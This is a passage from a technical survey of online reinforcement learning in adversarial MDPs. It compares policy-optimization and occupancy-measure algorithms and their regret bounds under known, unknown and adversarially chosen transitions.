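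η · H²A · q*(s)/q^k(s)

per episode. In O-REPS, the learner's own visits multiply the noise and cancel the denominator. Here the comparator's visits do, and nothing cancels. The ratio is 4 for state x. If a state lies behind ten such turns, all of which the comparator tries to make and the learner tries to avoid, it is 4¹⁰, about a million.

Many analyses simply assume that the ratio is bounded. Shani and colleagues (2020) did without this assumption, and their regret under bandit feedback grows like K^(2/3). A rough calculation shows how the mismatch can produce that rate. Suppose the learner adds a constant γ to the denominators of its cost estimates, as UOB-REPS does. The average square of an estimate is then at most about 1/γ, however rarely the learner visits the pair, but the added bias costs about γ per episode. Counting only powers of K, the regret is of order

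1/η + ηK/γ + γK.

The best choice is γ = K^(−1/3) and η = K^(−2/3), which makes every term K^(2/3).

### Dilated bonuses

Luo, Wei and Lee (2021), in *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, removed the comparator's weights by changing the costs. Let b^k(s) be the noise at state s, which is large where the learner rarely goes, and let V^π(b^k) be the expected total of b^k over an episode under policy π. The analysis above bounds the regret by R + Σ_k V^{π*}(b^k), where R is harmless but the sum can be very large. The corresponding sum for the learner, Σ_k V^{π^k}(b^k), is moderate because the learner seldom visits the states where b^k is large.

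Now let the learner act as if the costs were c^k − b^k, so that rarely visited states look cheaper. If the same bound held for these costs, it would read

Σ_k ( V^{π^k}(c^k − b^k) − V^{π*}(c^k − b^k) ) ≤ R + Σ_k V^{π*}(b^k).

The comparator's sum appears on both sides and cancels, so the regret on the true costs is at most R + Σ_k V^{π^k}(b^k). In the example, a bonus at x also makes left look better than right at the start state, so the learner visits x more often and learns which action is good there.

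The catch is that the bonuses enter the Q-values and make the updates noisier themselves. A larger b^k would cover this extra noise, but it would add noise of its own. Luo and colleagues break the circle with a slightly inflated Bellman equation for the bonuses:

B_h^k(s,a) = b_h^k(s) + (1 + 1/H) · Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π_{h+1}^k(a′|s′) · B_{h+1}^k(s′,a′).

Without the 1/H, B^k would be the ordinary Q-function of b^k. With suitable parameters, the bonuses at each step increase the noise at that step by at most 1/H of their own size, and the inflated bonus one step earlier offsets this increase. The terms cancel step by step until only the bonus at the start state remains. This bonus is at most (1 + 1/H)^H < 3 times V^{π^k}(b^k).

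With unknown transitions, the learner repeats the following steps.

1. It plays π_h^k(a|s) ∝ exp(−η · Σ_{j<k} ( Q̂_h^j(s,a) − B_h^j(s,a) )).
2. For each visited pair it sets Q̂ to the cost of the rest of the episode divided by u + γ, where u is the upper occupancy bound of UOB-REPS. For all other pairs Q̂ is zero.
3. It computes b^k(s) as the average, over its own action probabilities, of (3γH + H(u − l))/(u + γ), where l is the smallest probability of a visit that the confidence set allows.
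4. It works backwards through the inflated equation, using the transitions in the confidence set that make B^k largest.
5. It updates the confidence set whenever the number of visits to some pair has doubled.

With known transitions, u and l coincide, and b^k(s) is at most 3γHA/q^k(s). Luo and colleagues set γ = 2ηH, so the learner's expected bonuses total at most 6ηH³SA per episode. Choosing η to balance their sum over K episodes against the term of order H/η gives regret of order H²√(SAK), compared with H√(SAK) for O-REPS. With unknown transitions, the bound is H³S√(AK) + H⁴, whose leading term is again H times that of UOB-REPS.

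The extra factor arises because a Q-value can be as large as H, while a single cost is at most 1. With known transitions, this multiplies the noise term by H², and balancing the terms reduces this to a factor of H. With unknown transitions, an error in the probability of a visit multiplies a Q-value instead of a cost. The difference matters at realistic sizes. With 10 steps, 10 states per step, 5 actions and a million episodes, H³S√(AK) is about 22 million, more than twice the largest possible regret of 10 million.

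### Regularized Q-functions

Li and Tsuchiya, in a preprint of October 2026, attribute the extra factor to double counting. A cost at the last step enters the Q-estimates of all the earlier states on the path, and an analysis that bounds the noise separately at each state counts that cost again every time. Their algorithm still updates each state separately, but it replaces the ordinary Q-function with a regularized one:

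Q̃_h(s,a) = ĉ_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s,a) · Ṽ_{h+1}(s′)

Ṽ_h(s) = −(1/η) · ln Σ_a π_h(a|s) · exp(−η · Q̃_h(s,a)).

The first line is the usual Bellman equation with estimated costs. The second replaces the average over actions with a soft minimum, which gives low-cost actions more influence. If two equally likely actions have Q̃-values 0 and 4 and η is 0.05, the average is 2 and Ṽ is about 1.90. For small η, the reduction is roughly η/2 times the variance of Q̃ across the actions, here 0.05/2 × 4 = 0.1. States where the estimates vary a lot therefore get a slightly lower Ṽ, and the recursion carries the reduction back to earlier steps. Li and Tsuchiya prove that this has the same effect on the policy as subtracting an exploration bonus, so the algorithm needs no separate one.

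After each episode, the learner estimates the costs with the formula from UOB-REPS, computes Q̃ backwards with the most favourable transitions in the confidence set, and multiplies each action probability by exp(−η · Q̃) before normalizing. When the transitions are known, these local updates together find the policy π′ that minimizes

⟨q^{π′}, ĉ^k⟩ + (1/η) · Σ_{h,s} q_h^{π′}(s) · KL( π′_h(·|s) ‖ π_h^k(·|s) ),

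where KL is the relative entropy between two action distributions. O-REPS solves a similar problem, but its penalty also depends directly on how often the learner visits each state, which is why it needs the projection. The new penalty charges only for changes in the action probabilities, and backward dynamic programming solves the whole problem exactly.

This lets Li and Tsuchiya follow the proof for UOB-REPS instead of splitting the regret by state. The noise in an episode becomes η/2 times the average square of the total estimated cost along a path. Multiplying out the square gives a term for each estimate and a product for each pair of steps. The squared estimates contribute at most about A per state and the products at most 2H, or HS(A + 2H) in total. Balancing the noise against H ln A/η gives

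- H√(S(H+A)K) for known transitions, and
- H²S√(AK) for unknown transitions, where learning the dynamics dominates.

Both bounds hold with high probability, even if the adversary reacts to earlier episodes. When H is at most A, the first matches the bound for O-REPS up to constants and logarithms. The second matches the rate of UOB-REPS, plus a term of order H³S³A that grows only logarithmically with K. According to Li and Tsuchiya, a term of the same order appears when the analysis of UOB-REPS is written out.

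### A bonus equal to the variance

Schlisselberg and colleagues published a different fix, also as a preprint, in November 2026. Their algorithm, VOPO (Variance Optimistic Policy Optimization), keeps the performance difference lemma but measures the noise more precisely, with a version of the exponential weights bound that uses the variance of the Q-values across actions instead of their average square. Adding the same number to every action's Q-value changes the average square but not the variance. A bonus that depends only on the state therefore adds no noise at that state, which removes the circularity.

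VOPO maximizes rewards, so it adds its bonus:

b_h^k(s) = η · Var_{a∼π^k}( Q_h^k(s,a) + Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s,a) · B_{h+1}^k(s′) ),

where B_{h+1}^k(s′) is the total bonus that the learner expects from s′ onwards. The backward pass has already computed it by the time the learner reaches step h. The bonus equals the noise term exactly, so the comparator's share cancels without any inflation.

That leaves the variance along the learner's own path, which the older analysis bounds by H² at every step, or H³ per episode. But the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, and by the law of total variance the contributions of the individual steps add up to that variance. For example, if the first action decides with equal odds whether all H rewards are 0 or all are 1, the first step contributes H²/4 and later steps contribute nothing. If each action instead decides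 only its own reward, each step contributes 1/4. The bonuses also add some variance, but VOPO's analysis bounds the total by a constant times H².

With known transitions and full information, the noise term is therefore of order ηH²K, and the regret is H^(3/2)·√K. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour's method gives H²√K when one adapts it to episodes, and O-REPS gives H√K. Schlisselberg and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order

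H · √( K · min{ H ln A, ln(SA) } ).

O-REPS matches it in ordinary problems. VOPO matches it only when ln(SA) exceeds H ln A, which requires more than A^(H−1) states at each step. In other cases, policy optimization probably can't remove the last factor of √H while using a single learning rate η for all states. Suppose the first half of the episode consists of many small, separate decisions, and the second half of one decision worth about H. The small decisions need a large η and the large one needs a small η. The two parts contribute about H/η and ηH²K to the regret, so their sum is at least of order H^(3/2)·√K for every η.

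The main result concerns unknown transitions with full information. The learner runs VOPO on the observed transition frequencies as if they were correct, and adds an exploration bonus of β/N, capped at H, to the reward of a pair with N visits, where β is a parameter. It restarts VOPO whenever the number of visits to some pair reaches the next power of two, which happens at most about HSA·log K times. Each restart adds another H ln A/η to the regret bound, so together the restarts add about H²SA/η, ignoring logarithms. Choosing η to minimize the sum of this term and ηH²K gives a bound of order H²√(SAK), again ignoring logarithms.

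This rate scales with √S, while the rate for UC-O-REPS scales with S. The improvement comes from an argument by Zhang and colleagues, which requires that the policy at each step depend only on information about later steps. VOPO meets this requirement because it computes its policy backwards. Given the visit counts, the value function at step h+1 then doesn't depend on the outcomes the learner observed at step h. Errors in the estimated transitions therefore partly cancel, as they do with fixed costs, and contribute only H^(3/2)·√(SAK), the scale of the lower bound. The remaining gap of √H comes from VOPO itself, so an algorithm with the same backward structure and regret H√K under known transitions would close it.

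The bound has an additive term of order H⁵S²A, which is 50 million for the problem with 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, VOPO's guarantee for this problem is better than UC-O-REPS's only after about a billion episodes. The bound applies to expected regret against an oblivious adversary.

VOPO improves the best known rates under full information, but not under bandit feedback with known transitions. Schlisselberg and colleagues present its bandit-feedback rate of H^(3/2)·√(SAK) as an improvement of √H on earlier policy optimization. That is correct relative to Luo and colleagues, but Schlisselberg and colleagues don't cite the October preprint, whose rate of H√(S(H+A)K) is smaller by a factor of √(HA/(H+A)). This factor is at least 1 whenever there are two or more steps and two or more actions, and is about 1.8 for 10 steps and 5 actions.

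| Transitions and feedback | Luo and colleagues | Li and Tsuchiya | Schlisselberg and colleagues | Occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, full information | – | – | H^(3/2)·√K | H√K |
| Known, bandit | H²√(SAK) | H√(S(H+A)K) | H^(3/2)·√(SAK) | H√(SAK) |
| Unknown, full information | – | – | H²√(SAK) | H²S√(AK) |
| Unknown, bandit | H³S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) | – | H²S√(AK) |

### When the costs are random after all

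These guarantees hold in the worst case, but the learner can do much better if the costs are drawn independently in each episode from one fixed distribution. The gap of an action is the difference between its Q-value and that of the best action in the same state, under the average costs and the optimal policy. If the smallest gap g is positive, regret can grow like a power of log K. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm achieves this rate for random costs and √K for adversarial ones, without advance information about which kind will occur. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) traces the idea to a 2012 paper on bandits by Bubeck and Slivkins.

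One algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret with random costs and roughly √K regret with adversarial costs. With random costs, every inferior action adds at least g to the regret R, so the expected number of inferior actions, N, is at most R/g. If the algorithm also guarantees that R ≤ √(C·N), where C grows only logarithmically with K, then R ≤ √(C·R/g), and hence R ≤ C/g. With adversarial costs, the bound N ≤ R/g no longer holds, but N is at most HK, so the guarantee still gives R ≤ √(C·HK).

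Jin and Luo (2020) designed such an algorithm for MDPs with known transitions, and Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) extended the approach to unknown ones. Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023) achieved the same with policy optimization. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) lists the rates of Dann and colleagues for unknown transitions and bandit feedback. These rates convert to H³S√(AK) for adversarial costs and H⁶S²A·log²K/g for random ones. If an adversary changes random costs by a total of C, the regret is of order U + √(UC), where U is the bound without interference.

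Adversarial costs can also be easier than the worst case, and data-dependent bounds reflect this. Li and colleagues replace HK in the leading term with the smallest of several measures:

- the total cost of the best fixed policy, or HK minus that total,
- the summed squared distance of the costs from a fixed cost function,
- the summed change in the costs from one episode to the next.

If the best policy pays only 0.01 per episode in a problem with 10 steps, the first measure is a thousandth of HK, and the leading term shrinks by a factor of about 32. Writing m for the smallest measure, the bound under bandit feedback is

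H^(5/2)·S·√(Am) + HS·√(AW),

where W adds up how much the future cost varies across the possible next states. W is zero in a deterministic environment. In general no algorithm can avoid a term of this kind, because a learner that doesn't know the transitions incurs regret even when the costs never change. The new algorithm also has polylogarithmic regret under random costs, although its bound there, H⁶S⁴A·log²K/g, is S² times larger than that of Dann and colleagues. Li and Tsuchiya expect regularized Q-functions to reduce the dependence on H in this setting, but they leave the proof to future work.

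### Seeing only the total cost

Under aggregate feedback, the learner observes its path through the states and the total cost of the episode, but not the cost of each step.

Policy optimization adapts well to this because the learner can use the total cost in place of the Q-value. When the learner visits s and takes action a, the total is the cost before s plus the cost from s onwards. The expected cost before s doesn't depend on the action at s, so it raises the estimates for all actions there by the same amount. Exponential weights cancels this shift when it normalizes the probabilities.

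Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) obtained H²√(SAK) for known transitions and H³S√(AK) for unknown ones. The first rate matches the lower bound when SA ≥ H², so hiding the individual costs raises the best possible rate by a factor of H when the transitions are known. The 2021 bounds for dilated bonuses have the same rates. That learner observes every cost it incurs, but its Q-estimates use only the sum of the remaining costs. The two repairs of 2026 instead estimate the cost or reward of each state-action pair separately.

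*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gave the first best-of-both-worlds algorithms for aggregate feedback. With known transitions, the algorithms' regret grows like log K for random costs and √K for adversarial ones. The paper also proves matching lower bounds for both cases.

### Too many states to list

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states. To avoid this, theorists assume that states share structure. In a linear MDP, the learner knows a vector φ(s,a) of d features for every pair, and both the transition probabilities and the costs are linear in it:

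p_h(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ_h(s′) and c_h^k(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h^k.

The vectors ψ and θ are unknown, and the adversary chooses θ again for every episode. With full information, policy optimization achieves a √K rate. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) credits this rate to Sherman and colleagues (2024) for oblivious adversaries and to Cassel and Rosenberg (2024) for adaptive ones.

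Bandit feedback proved much harder. Luo and colleagues obtained the first sublinear bound for unknown transitions, K^(14/15). At that rate, halving the average regret per episode takes about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times as many episodes. Later papers lowered the exponent to 8/9, 6/7 and 3/4. In 2024 Liu, Wei and Zimmert also reached √K, but their algorithm goes through an exponentially large set of policies.

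In an October preprint, *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026) give an algorithm with √K regret and polynomial running time. It replaces local updates with a method that describes each policy by its expected features at every step, a list of dH numbers that plays the role of an occupancy measure. The expected cost is linear in this list, but the learner doesn't know which lists a policy can produce, so it maintains a region that contains all of them with high probability. Before each episode, it runs exponential weights over the region and selects 2dH test points. For each point, it uses past data either to construct a mixture of policies whose expected features are close to the point, or to show that no policy can produce the point and cut off that part of the region. Once it has a mixture for every point, it plays a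 policy from one of the mixtures at random.

The algorithm needs only aggregate feedback, and its regret against an oblivious adversary is at most of order d⁵H^(9/2)·√K. The rate in K is optimal, but the factors in d and H are very large. With 10 features and 10 steps, the regret bound falls below the trivial bound HK only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

In a linear mixture MDP, the features φ(s′|s,a) also depend on the next state, and the transition probability is their inner product with an unknown vector. The costs can be arbitrary. Li and Tsuchiya extend their algorithm to this model and obtain a bound of H√(SAK) + dH²S^(3/2)·√K, which matches the best bound from occupancy measures. The bound still depends on the number of states, and its second term is smaller than H²S√(AK), the rate without any linear structure, only if the number of actions exceeds d²S.

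## Adversarial transitions

The algorithms for adversarial costs all require a fixed transition function. If an adversary also picks a new transition function for every episode, static regret can still grow like √K, but the computation becomes intractable, and the factor in front of √K may be exponential in H. That factor depends on what the learner observes after each episode and on the policies it is compared with.

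### Why the earlier methods fail

If the adversary swaps the effects of left and right in every even episode of the two-step example, left leads to x with probability 0.8 in odd episodes and 0.2 in even ones. A learner that goes left with probability 0.9 then reaches x with probability 0.74 in odd episodes and 0.26 in even ones. The same policy therefore has different occupancy measures in odd and even episodes.

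O-REPS and UOB-REPS search a fixed polytope for the occupancy measure with the lowest total cost. Here the polytope changes between episodes, and the best fixed policy corresponds to a different point each time, so mirror descent has no fixed target. Confidence sets also fail, because a learner who takes both actions equally often will conclude from the counts that each action leads to x about half the time, which is not true in any episode.

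Policy optimization has a related problem. The performance difference lemma still holds within each episode, but it weights states by how often the comparator visits them, and these weights now change between episodes. Suppose that in some state, action 1 costs 1 in odd episodes and 0 in even ones, while action 2 does the reverse. A learner who picks between them uniformly at random has zero expected regret in that state if all episodes count equally. But if the adversary's transitions take the comparator there only in even episodes, the comparator can always take action 1 at no cost, and the learner's expected weighted regret is K/4.

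### Policies with a memory

When only the costs change, a policy's average cost over all episodes equals its cost under the average cost function, so some Markov policy is always among the best fixed policies.

When the transitions change between episodes, a Markov policy may no longer be optimal. Suppose the start state leads to u in odd episodes and to v in even ones, and both lead to w. In odd episodes, going left from w leads to a state with cost 0 and going right leads to a state with cost 1. In even episodes, the two destinations are swapped. A Markov policy acts the same way at w in both kinds of episode, so its average cost is 0.5 whichever actions it chooses. A history-dependent policy that goes left after u and right after v has cost 0. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal policy under adversarial transitions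 must depend on the history.

Markov regret is static regret against the best fixed Markov policy, and history-dependent regret is static regret against the best fixed policy with memory. History-dependent regret is at least as large as Markov regret, and its benchmark comes from a far larger set. With 10 states and 2 actions, a Markov policy has to specify what to do in 10 situations at step 20, while a history-dependent policy has to cover 20¹⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁴.

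### Full information: few episodes, too much computation

If the learner sees the whole cost function and the whole transition function after each episode, it can work out what every policy would have paid. It can then run exponential weights with each of the A^(HS) deterministic Markov policies as an option. The logarithm of that number is HS ln A and an episode costs at most H, so Markov regret is at most of order

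H · √(K · HS ln A) = √(H³SK ln A).

In their paper on partially adversarial transitions, Schlisselberg and colleagues credit this bound to the published version of Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*. The preprint has a √T rate for T rounds if the transition probabilities satisfy a uniform mixing condition.

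For a problem with 10 states per step, 2 actions and 20 steps, the bound falls below the largest possible regret, HK, after only 200 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the learner would have to keep a probability for each of 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) policies.

A much faster algorithm probably doesn't exist. According to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022), Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that the problem is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, each example is a random string of bits with a label that indicates whether the bits at certain secret positions have an odd sum, but noise flips some of the labels. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the positions.

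One can encode this problem in an MDP with two states per step. At each step the learner includes or skips the next bit, and the state records whether the sum of the included bits is odd. The adversary draws a new string for every episode and builds it into the transitions, so that including a 1 changes the state and including a 0 doesn't. The episode costs 1 if the final state differs from the label. A fixed policy that includes exactly the secret positions incurs this cost only when the label is wrong, so a learner with low regret would have to predict the labels almost as well.

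Schlisselberg and colleagues also prove that √(H³SK ln A) is the best possible rate. Their adversary reserves a block of episodes for each pair of a state and a step in the first half of the episode. In each block, it leads the learner straight to that state, where a single decision determines the costs of the whole second half. This creates about HS separate learning problems, each with about K/(HS) episodes and costs of order H. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows every transition function in advance.

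### Hidden transitions: a lock with no feedback

Usually the learner sees only its own path. In this case, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that the regret of every algorithm is at least of order

min{ √(2^H · K), K }

in some problem with two actions and at most two states per step. The proof uses a kind of combination lock, which Schlisselberg and colleagues extend to A actions.

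In their version, the adversary secretly fixes a sequence of H actions. At each step, one state is good and the other is bad. The learner starts in the good state and keeps reaching the good state as long as it picks the secret actions. After one wrong action, it is in the bad state at every remaining step of the episode. A learner that plays the whole secret sequence incurs a final cost of 1 with probability slightly below one half, and any other learner incurs it with probability one half.

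The adversary tosses a new coin for every step of every episode to decide which of the two states is the good one. The states that the learner sees are therefore a series of coin tosses, and they contain no information about whether its last action was right. If the names of the states were fixed, the learner could map the transitions one step at a time, which would take a few dozen episodes with 2 actions and 20 steps. Instead, its only evidence is the final cost, which depends on the whole sequence of actions. The learner faces a bandit problem with A^H options, or about a million in the same example, and it needs at least that order of episodes before its average regret can become small. The best fixed policy is a Markov policy, since it plays the secret action at each step in either state. Memory doesn't help the learner, and Tian and colleagues' bound also covers learners that have it.

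The lock would be useless if the adversary had to reveal the transition function at the end of each episode, because the learner could learn the secret actions from it after one episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues work out how Markov regret depends on the two kinds of feedback. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Costs the learner sees | Transitions the learner sees | Upper bound | Lower bound |
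|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | H^(3/2)·√(SK) | H^(3/2)·√(SK) |
| Visited pairs | All | H^(3/2)·S√(AK) | H^(3/2)·√(SAK) |
| All | Its own path | – | √(A^(H−1)·SK) |
| Visited pairs | Its own path | H^(3/2)·√(A^H·SK) | √(A^H·SK) |

So Markov regret becomes exponential in H only when the learner can't see the transitions. Schlisselberg and colleagues describe the bounds in the last row as matching, but this ignores a factor of H^(3/2) in their proof.

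The algorithm for the last row again runs exponential weights over all deterministic Markov policies. After each episode, it divides the observed total cost by the combined probability of all policies that would have taken the same actions in the visited states, and assigns the result to each of these policies. It doesn't need to know the transitions. If the adversary's transitions are deterministic, the policies fall into at most A^H groups, one for each action sequence, so the noise grows with A^H rather than with the number of policies, A^(HS).

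Revealing the transitions doesn't help in the same way when the learner is compared with history-dependent policies. Liu and colleagues study Markov games, in which the next state depends on the actions of both the learner and an opponent. When the opponent changes policy between episodes, the transition function changes for the learner. If the opponent discloses its policy after each episode, the learner can achieve regret of order H²S√(AK) against the best Markov policy, where A is the number of action pairs. But regret against the best history-dependent policy is still at least of order min{K, 2^H}, even if the opponent plays only deterministic Markov policies. If the learner sees the opponent's actions but not its policies, regret against the best Markov policy also has an exponential lower bound, min{K, 2^H}/H, for an opponent that picks one of just H Markov policies at random in every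 episode.

Wang and colleagues show that when all transitions are adversarial, the optimal rate for history-dependent regret is √((SA)^H · K) in the present notation, with a matching lower bound. For 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, (SA)^H is about 10²⁶, so the upper bound falls below HK only after about 2.6 × 10²³ episodes. The table's upper bound for regret against Markov policies falls below HK after about 200 million episodes. Both bounds are sublinear in K, but the first has no practical use for a problem of this size.

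### A claim that contradicts the lower bounds

Yu and Sra (2019), in *Efficient Policy Learning for Non-Stationary MDPs under Adversarial Manipulation*, claim a regret bound with no exponential factor for a setting that includes the lock. In this setting, rewards and transitions can change arbitrarily between episodes, even in response to the learner's policy. The learner sees only its own path and rewards, and its regret is measured against the best fixed Markov policy.

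Yu and Sra's bound is √(SATH³), where T counts steps, so it equals H²√(SAK) here. With 2 states, 2 actions and 40 steps, this is 3,200·√K. The lower bound, up to a constant, is about a million times √K once K exceeds 2⁴⁰. No constants can reconcile the two, because the lower bound grows exponentially with H and Yu and Sra's bound grows only polynomially. Their algorithm also runs in polynomial time, so it would solve the parity problem. Even for fixed transitions, its rate would be better by a factor of √S than the best one known under bandit feedback.

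The proof seems to go wrong when it adds up the regret of the individual states. The algorithm runs a separate bandit method for every state and step, and each method has low regret over the episodes in which the learner visits its state. But the performance difference lemma weights each state by how often the comparator visits it, not the learner, and the proof treats these weightings as interchangeable. In a lock with 20 steps, the comparator is always on the good side at the last step, while a learner that has been guessing is there about once in 2¹⁹ (roughly half a million) episodes. Almost everything the learner observes at that step therefore comes from the bad side, where its action makes no difference.

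Yu and Sra also co-wrote the four-author paper by Tian and colleagues. The polynomial bound does not hold for arbitrary transitions.

### Settling for the value of the game

One response to the lower bounds is to choose an easier benchmark. Tian and colleagues compare the learner with the minimax value of a Markov game, the reward a player can secure against the strongest opponent. In the lock, an opponent who controls the transitions can stop anyone from getting through, so the minimax value is low and the learner matches it without finding the secret sequence. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark grows like K^(2/3), even though the learner never sees the opponent's actions.

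Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) improve the rate to H^(3/2)·S√(AK) in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. Their benchmark, the empirical Nash value, is more demanding than the minimax value but weaker than the best fixed policy.

Policy regret accounts for how an adaptive opponent would have reacted if the learner had followed the benchmark policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* proves that sample-efficient learning is impossible on this measure if the opponent has unbounded memory or changes its behaviour over time.

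### When only a few steps are adversarial

The other response is to let the adversary change the transitions at only Λ fixed steps per episode, as in the model of Schlisselberg and colleagues. Changes at those steps can be of any size, and all costs may still change. Bounds for corrupted episodes grow with the total amount of change, so they would be linear in K even if Λ were 1.

The algorithm separates the part of a visit that the policy controls from the part that the adversary controls. A condition κ lists the state, the action and the next state for every adversarial step so far. The conditioned occupancy measure μ_h(s,a,κ) is the probability that the learner follows κ and then takes action a in state s at step h, calculated as if every adversarial transition listed in κ were certain once the learner has taken the listed action. The actual probability of those transitions in episode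 k is the product of their individual probabilities, ρ^k(κ). Together they give the ordinary occupancy measure:

q_h^k(s,a) = Σ_κ μ_h(s,a,κ) · ρ^k(κ).

In the example with swapped actions, only the first step is adversarial. For a learner who goes left with probability 0.9, the condition "left, then x" has μ = 0.9 in every episode, and "right, then x" has μ = 0.1. The corresponding values of ρ are 0.8 and 0.2 in odd episodes, and 0.2 and 0.8 in even ones. The sums are still 0.74 and 0.26, but only ρ now varies between episodes.

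Since μ doesn't depend on the adversary, the set of possible μ is a fixed polytope, and mirror descent works again. The algorithm, COM-OMD, is a modified version of UOB-REPS.

1. At each step, the learner picks an action based on the current state and the condition so far.
2. It updates its confidence intervals for the fixed steps. It doesn't try to estimate the adversarial ones.
3. It estimates costs with the formula from UOB-REPS, but for combinations (s,a,κ) instead of state-action pairs. The bound u is now the largest value of μ that the intervals allow.
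4. It updates μ by mirror descent and derives the next policy from it.

The learner does not need to know ρ, because the random outcomes already weight its cost estimates by ρ. Suppose x costs 1 in an odd episode. The learner goes left and lands in x with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Dividing the cost by μ = 0.9 gives an estimate of 1.11 when the learner reaches x and 0.8 on average, which is the true cost times ρ.

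The only history the resulting policy uses is what happened at the adversarial steps. This is enough to compete with every history-dependent policy, because the other steps follow the same dynamics in every episode and their outcomes carry no information about the adversary's current choices.

The exponential factor comes from the size of the table. Because μ treats each adversarial transition as certain, its entries for one step no longer add up to 1. In the example, going left counts fully towards both x and y, so the total is 2. In general it can reach S^Λ, which raises the first term of the mirror-descent bound to about HS^Λ/η. The noise term is of order ηHK(SA)^(Λ+1). If the adversarial steps are consecutive, each one begins where the last one ended, so fewer conditions are possible and the noise falls to ηHK·S²A^(Λ+1). Balancing the terms gives history-dependent regret of order

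- H√(K · S^(2Λ+1) · A^(Λ+1)) in general, and
- H√(K · S^(Λ+2) · A^(Λ+1)) for consecutive steps.

Learning the fixed transitions adds H²S√(AK) + H³S²A to both rates. In the abstract of their paper, Schlisselberg and colleagues give the rate for consecutive steps as H√(K(SA)^(Λ+1)), which is smaller by a factor of √S than the rate in their theorem.

For 10 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and one adversarial step, the rate in the abstract falls below HK after 400 episodes and the rate in the theorem after 4,000. The full bound, which includes the additional terms, falls below HK after about 250,000 episodes. Most of that number comes from learning the fixed transitions, since the same formula with no adversarial step gives about 210,000.

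Each additional adversarial step multiplies the leading term of the required number of episodes by SA = 20 if the steps are consecutive and by S²A = 200 in general. With five steps, this term is 6.4 × 10⁸ in the consecutive case and 6.4 × 10¹² in general. Some exponential growth in Λ is unavoidable, because the adversary can use its Λ steps to build a smaller lock.

Markov regret grows more slowly if the adversarial steps are consecutive. A second algorithm treats them as a single block and commits to a complete Markov policy for the block when it gets there. The condition then consists only of the state where the block begins, the chosen policy and the state where the block ends. This keeps the total of the table at or below S, and the bound becomes

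H√(K · S³ · A^(Λ+1)),

plus the same additional terms. Each further step now multiplies the number of episodes by only A = 2, and five steps require 64,000 by the leading term. The computation is the obstacle here. With five steps there are 2⁵⁰ policies for the block, about 10¹⁵, and Schlisselberg and colleagues leave open whether an efficient version exists. COM-OMD's running time is polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, H and K.

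Both algorithms require the set of adversarial steps as input. If the learner knows only how many there are, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set and choose among the copies with EXP3, the bandit version of exponential weights. For 5 adversarial steps out of 20, there are 15,504 copies. Only the copy that plays an episode learns from it, so the learner also picks a copy uniformly at random with probability ξ to make sure the right one gets enough data. Over K episodes, this exploration adds about ξK to the regret, and having less data for each copy adds about √(K/ξ). Setting ξ = K^(−1/3) makes both terms K^(2/3). For a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, while √K is 1,000. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that the K^(2/3) rate is optimal, because it comes from the generic way of combining the copies and not from a lower bound.

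## Corrupted episodes: the first algorithm

When an adversary picks a new transition function for every episode, regret can be exponential in H. A learner can avoid this if one fixed MDP generates most of the episodes and the adversary replaces it in only C of them. Lykouris and colleagues proposed this model in 2019, with an algorithm whose regret grows like √K when C is constant. They describe their result as the first sublinear bound for changing transitions when the learner sees only its own path. A short version appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2021, and the journal version was published in 2025.

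### The model

The fixed MDP, M, is called the nominal MDP. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and all steps share one transition function. Before episode k, the learner commits to a randomized policy π^k, a probability distribution over deterministic Markov policies. The adversary sees this distribution and everything the learner observed in earlier episodes, but not which deterministic policy the learner will draw. The adversary then either leaves the episode alone or replaces the nominal MDP with any other MDP, which can have a different start state and can have rewards and transitions that differ from step to step. The learner is never told which episodes were corrupted and doesn't know C.

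Write M_k for the MDP that governs episode k, and V^{M_k,π} for the expected reward of policy π in it. Then

Regret = Σ_k ( max_π V^{M_k,π} − V^{M_k,π^k} ).

The benchmark knows each episode's actual MDP, corrupted or not, but not the random outcomes. The proofs use a simpler expression in which both policies play in the nominal MDP:

Regret ≤ Σ_k ( max_π V^{M,π} − V^{M,π^k} ) + CH.

This holds because the learner can lose at most H in a corrupted episode. The corruption still affects the sum because the learner chooses its policies using data from all episodes.

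No algorithm can avoid a loss of order CH. Suppose each episode consists of H separate choices between two actions, and in the C corrupted episodes the adversary gives a reward of 1 only for the action the learner is less likely to take. The learner collects at most half of the available reward, so it loses at least CH/2.

### Why the standard methods fail

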